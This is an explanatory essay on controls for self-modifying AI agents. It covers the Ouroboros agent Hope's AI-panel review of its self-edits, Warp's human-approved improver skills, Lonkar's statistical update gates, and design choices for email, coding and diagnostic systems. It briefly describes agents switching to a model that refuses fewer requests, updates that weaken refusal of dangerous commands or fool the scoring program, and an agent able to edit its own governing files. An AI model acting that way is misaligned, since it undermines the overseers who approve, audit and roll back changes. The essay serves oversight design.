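Hope, an Ouroboros agent, has been talking to people through channels such as web chat, Discord and email since February 2026. By 6 August, about 3,600 people had taken part. They could report faults and propose features, but Hope decided which changes to pursue. Its owner could restrict or stop it, and Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of Hope resisting a shutdown.

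It is hard to set limits on a system like this, because a rule that protects certain files doesn't cover everything that can change an agent's behaviour. Razzhigaev and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches to another company's model, which may refuse fewer requests or cost far more while the agent looks the same to users. They therefore treat the choice of model as a setting that needs an audit trail.

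The best reply is to limit what the agent can do, as the payment cap does for the insurer's agent. But a €500 limit on each payment still allows many bad payments of €499, so the owner also needs a cap on the total.

### The system adapts freely but keeps a record

A log with rollback interrupts people least, because nobody has to approve anything in advance. Ouroboros stores its program in Git, which records every saved version of a project's files, so people can restore an earlier version. Hope saved 1,085 changes to itself in 161 days, or nearly seven a day.

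Someone still has to notice that a change was bad. When Hope began sending some messages twice, users noticed, and the agent then found the cause and added a check for duplicates. A small decline in the agent's judgement would be harder to spot than a repeated message.

Average performance can also hide serious declines. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, agents learned one kind of trading task, then three others, and were retested on the first. Agents using a method called SkillOpt forgot more than baseline agents, which had learned nothing in between. The extra loss averaged 0.53 points, but it was 5.20 points when the comparison covered only the worst tenth of cases. An owner who watched only the average might never roll back the agents that needed it. With most of the other methods, agents forgot less than the baseline agents did, so this problem isn't inevitable.

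Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that rollback can't undo what a system has done in the outside world. Designers can make more actions reversible, for instance by having an agent move files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, or by holding outgoing emails for a few minutes. These measures only help if someone checks the bin or outbox in time.

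Even inside the system, a version history protects only what someone has saved to it. Nearly all of Hope's working files were once deleted before the latest changes had been saved to the history. A separate rescue mechanism that the agent had already built was triggered before an operator reset.

<br>

### A separate review before each change

In Ouroboros, changes to the core program go through a review before they take effect:

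1. Ordinary code runs a set of fixed checks.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed edit, a short code that changes if the edit does.
3. A panel of AI models reviews the edit against a written set of principles.
4. The system compares the fingerprint again and stops if anything changed during the review.
5. If the edit passes, it becomes part of the program that handles later tasks.

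Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the panel reviewed 1,522 attempts by Hope to edit itself, with a "recent" block rate of 63.5%. Over the whole period, that rate would leave only about 556 approved edits, far fewer than the 1,085 saved changes. The panel may have been more lenient earlier, or the figures may cover different sets of changes. The panel does block many edits, but the block rate doesn't show whether they are the right ones, and nobody has measured how many harmful edits it lets through.

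Ouroboros also performs well as a coding agent, scoring 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after an audit, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier system. The test ran with self-modification off and didn't include a version that had never modified itself, so the score doesn't show how much the reviewed changes helped.

*How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes two skills, or instruction files, used at Warp, a company that makes software for programmers. A base skill guides an agent's daily work. An improver skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's output with people's corrections, and proposes a small edit to the base skill. The edit takes effect only after a person approves it.

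In one case, an agent that sorts bug reports and feature requests left out the label "ready to spec", which means contributors can start planning a solution. A staff member explained the mistake in a comment. The improver then proposed using the label whenever a report describes a real problem, even if nobody has settled on a design.

Human review matters because an agent can draw the wrong lesson from a valid complaint. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes Buzz, an agent that drafts replies to social media posts. When staff objected that a reply sounded like marketing, Buzz would add a narrow rule, such as never mentioning prices in the first sentence. Warp wanted a broader principle, that replies to frustrated people should start with empathy. Warp now uses a separate skill to turn feedback into principles. Staff give feedback by adding an emoji that shows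 what they actually did, and once a day Buzz proposes edits for them to review.

Warp combines review with a limit on edits. In its guide for other developers, *Build a self-improving agent*, the improver may edit only one companion file, not the shared base skill. These accounts show that a company can run such a system during normal work. They don't include error rates from before and after, and both Warp and Anthropic, which published Segner's article, have products to promote.

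### What should a review require?

Lonkar proposes a stricter procedure. The developer freezes the new version, then tests it on fresh tasks that played no part in creating it. If $\Delta$ is the change in a score, the update must satisfy

$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} \geq \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_k \geq -\epsilon_k \text{ for every protected ability } k.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest loss the developer will tolerate in ability $k$. Suppose an update to a coding agent raises the share of bugs it fixes from 60% to 66%, but lowers its refusal rate for dangerous commands from 98% to 95%. If the developer tolerates a drop of only one percentage point in the refusal rate, the update fails, however many bugs it fixes. Any update must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions, and then a trial with limited exposure.

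Lin and colleagues explain that a separate safety condition is useful because a test that rewards only task performance may systematically discard the safer versions of an agent.

Careful testing takes a lot of data. Lonkar's method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious statistical bound. If scores run from 0 to 1, the number of fresh tasks needed to compare two versions on one measure is about

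$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{t^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of overstating the improvement by more than $t$. With a 5% risk and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is about 2,400. The full method needs further tasks to check the scoring program, because an update may change an agent's style in ways that fool it. This effort could be reasonable for a monthly release, but not for every note an assistant saves. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the procedure on a real agent.

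Human reviewers may also approve changes by habit, as the software testers in Anthropic's experiment seemed to do. Warp reduces the number of decisions by grouping feedback into a daily or weekly proposal, which shows the exact edit and the comments behind it. In its guide, Warp asks reviewers to check whether the lesson applies beyond one case and whether the edit stays in the permitted file. Nobody has tested whether this keeps Warp's reviewers attentive, but a company could test it by occasionally inserting a bad edit and seeing who rejects it.

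AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can share the agent's blind spots, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping the power to approve updates separate from the ability to propose them. Changes to the reviewer should need approval from an authority that the update can't modify. Ouroboros seems to meet this standard only partly. The stop command is outside the agent's control, but in *Pro* mode the agent can edit files that govern it if the panel agrees.

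When the goal is clear, an automated test can replace the human reviewer, as Warp's founder, Lloyd, suggests in *Setting up a Skill-based improvement loop*. A program can check whether code runs, for example, but not whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful.

### Choosing a design

Each column below gives the conditions that suit one design.

| | Suggestions | Limits | Log and rollback | Separate review |
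|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of errors | Low or moderate | Can be high, if the limit blocks the worst errors | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Helpful but not essential | Not essential for errors the limit prevents | Essential, including effects outside the system | Less important, because testing comes first |
| Quality of feedback | Can be ambiguous, if the user can judge it | Reliable enough to improve results within the range | Clear and quick, so people notice mistakes | Good test data or expert reviewers |
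| Speed of change in the environment | Slow enough for people to decide | Can be fast | Can be fast | Slow enough to allow testing |
| User skill | Enough to judge a suggestion | Needed to set the limits, but not in daily use | Enough to recognize and reverse a mistake | Needed by the reviewer more than the user |

If the conditions point to different designs, the choice should generally depend most on how severe and reversible errors would be. A fast-changing environment makes adaptation more valuable, but doesn't guarantee it will work. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, no method reliably adapted after a trading rule changed. The method that did best after two chances to learn the new rule was the worst at applying what it had learned to similar new tasks. If a system needs to adapt quickly but can't do so safely, it may be better to switch it off until someone has tested a new version.

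An *email sorter* can mostly use a log with rollback. Its user gives clear feedback by moving a message to another folder, and can usually reverse a mistake the same way. But hiding a message about a deadline could do lasting harm, so a fixed limit should stop the sorter from deleting messages or hiding those from known contacts. It could suggest broader changes, such as archiving everything from one company, and let the user decide.

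A *coding agent* needs a mix of controls because its changes vary in importance. It can save notes about a single project freely if the user can read and delete them. Changes to skills that affect every project should go through a separate review, in which they are tested on old tasks and proposed weekly to an experienced programmer. The tests provide useful feedback but can miss security flaws. Fixed permissions should keep the agent away from live customer data, since restoring an old skill won't recover a deleted database. A beginner who can't judge a change to a skill needs tighter limits on the agent and someone else to review the change.

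A *diagnostic device* that looks for cancer should normally stay locked between reviewed updates. A missed tumour can be fatal, and feedback about the error may arrive months later or never, because doctors may not order further tests for patients the device has cleared. Most doctors can't judge a change to the device's model, even though they can judge a diagnosis. The manufacturer should test each new version on fresh cases, in the US possibly under a predetermined change control plan. A hospital could still adjust the alert threshold within a tested range. If it buys a new scanner that produces different images, it should stop relying on the device for those images until the manufacturer has tested it on them.
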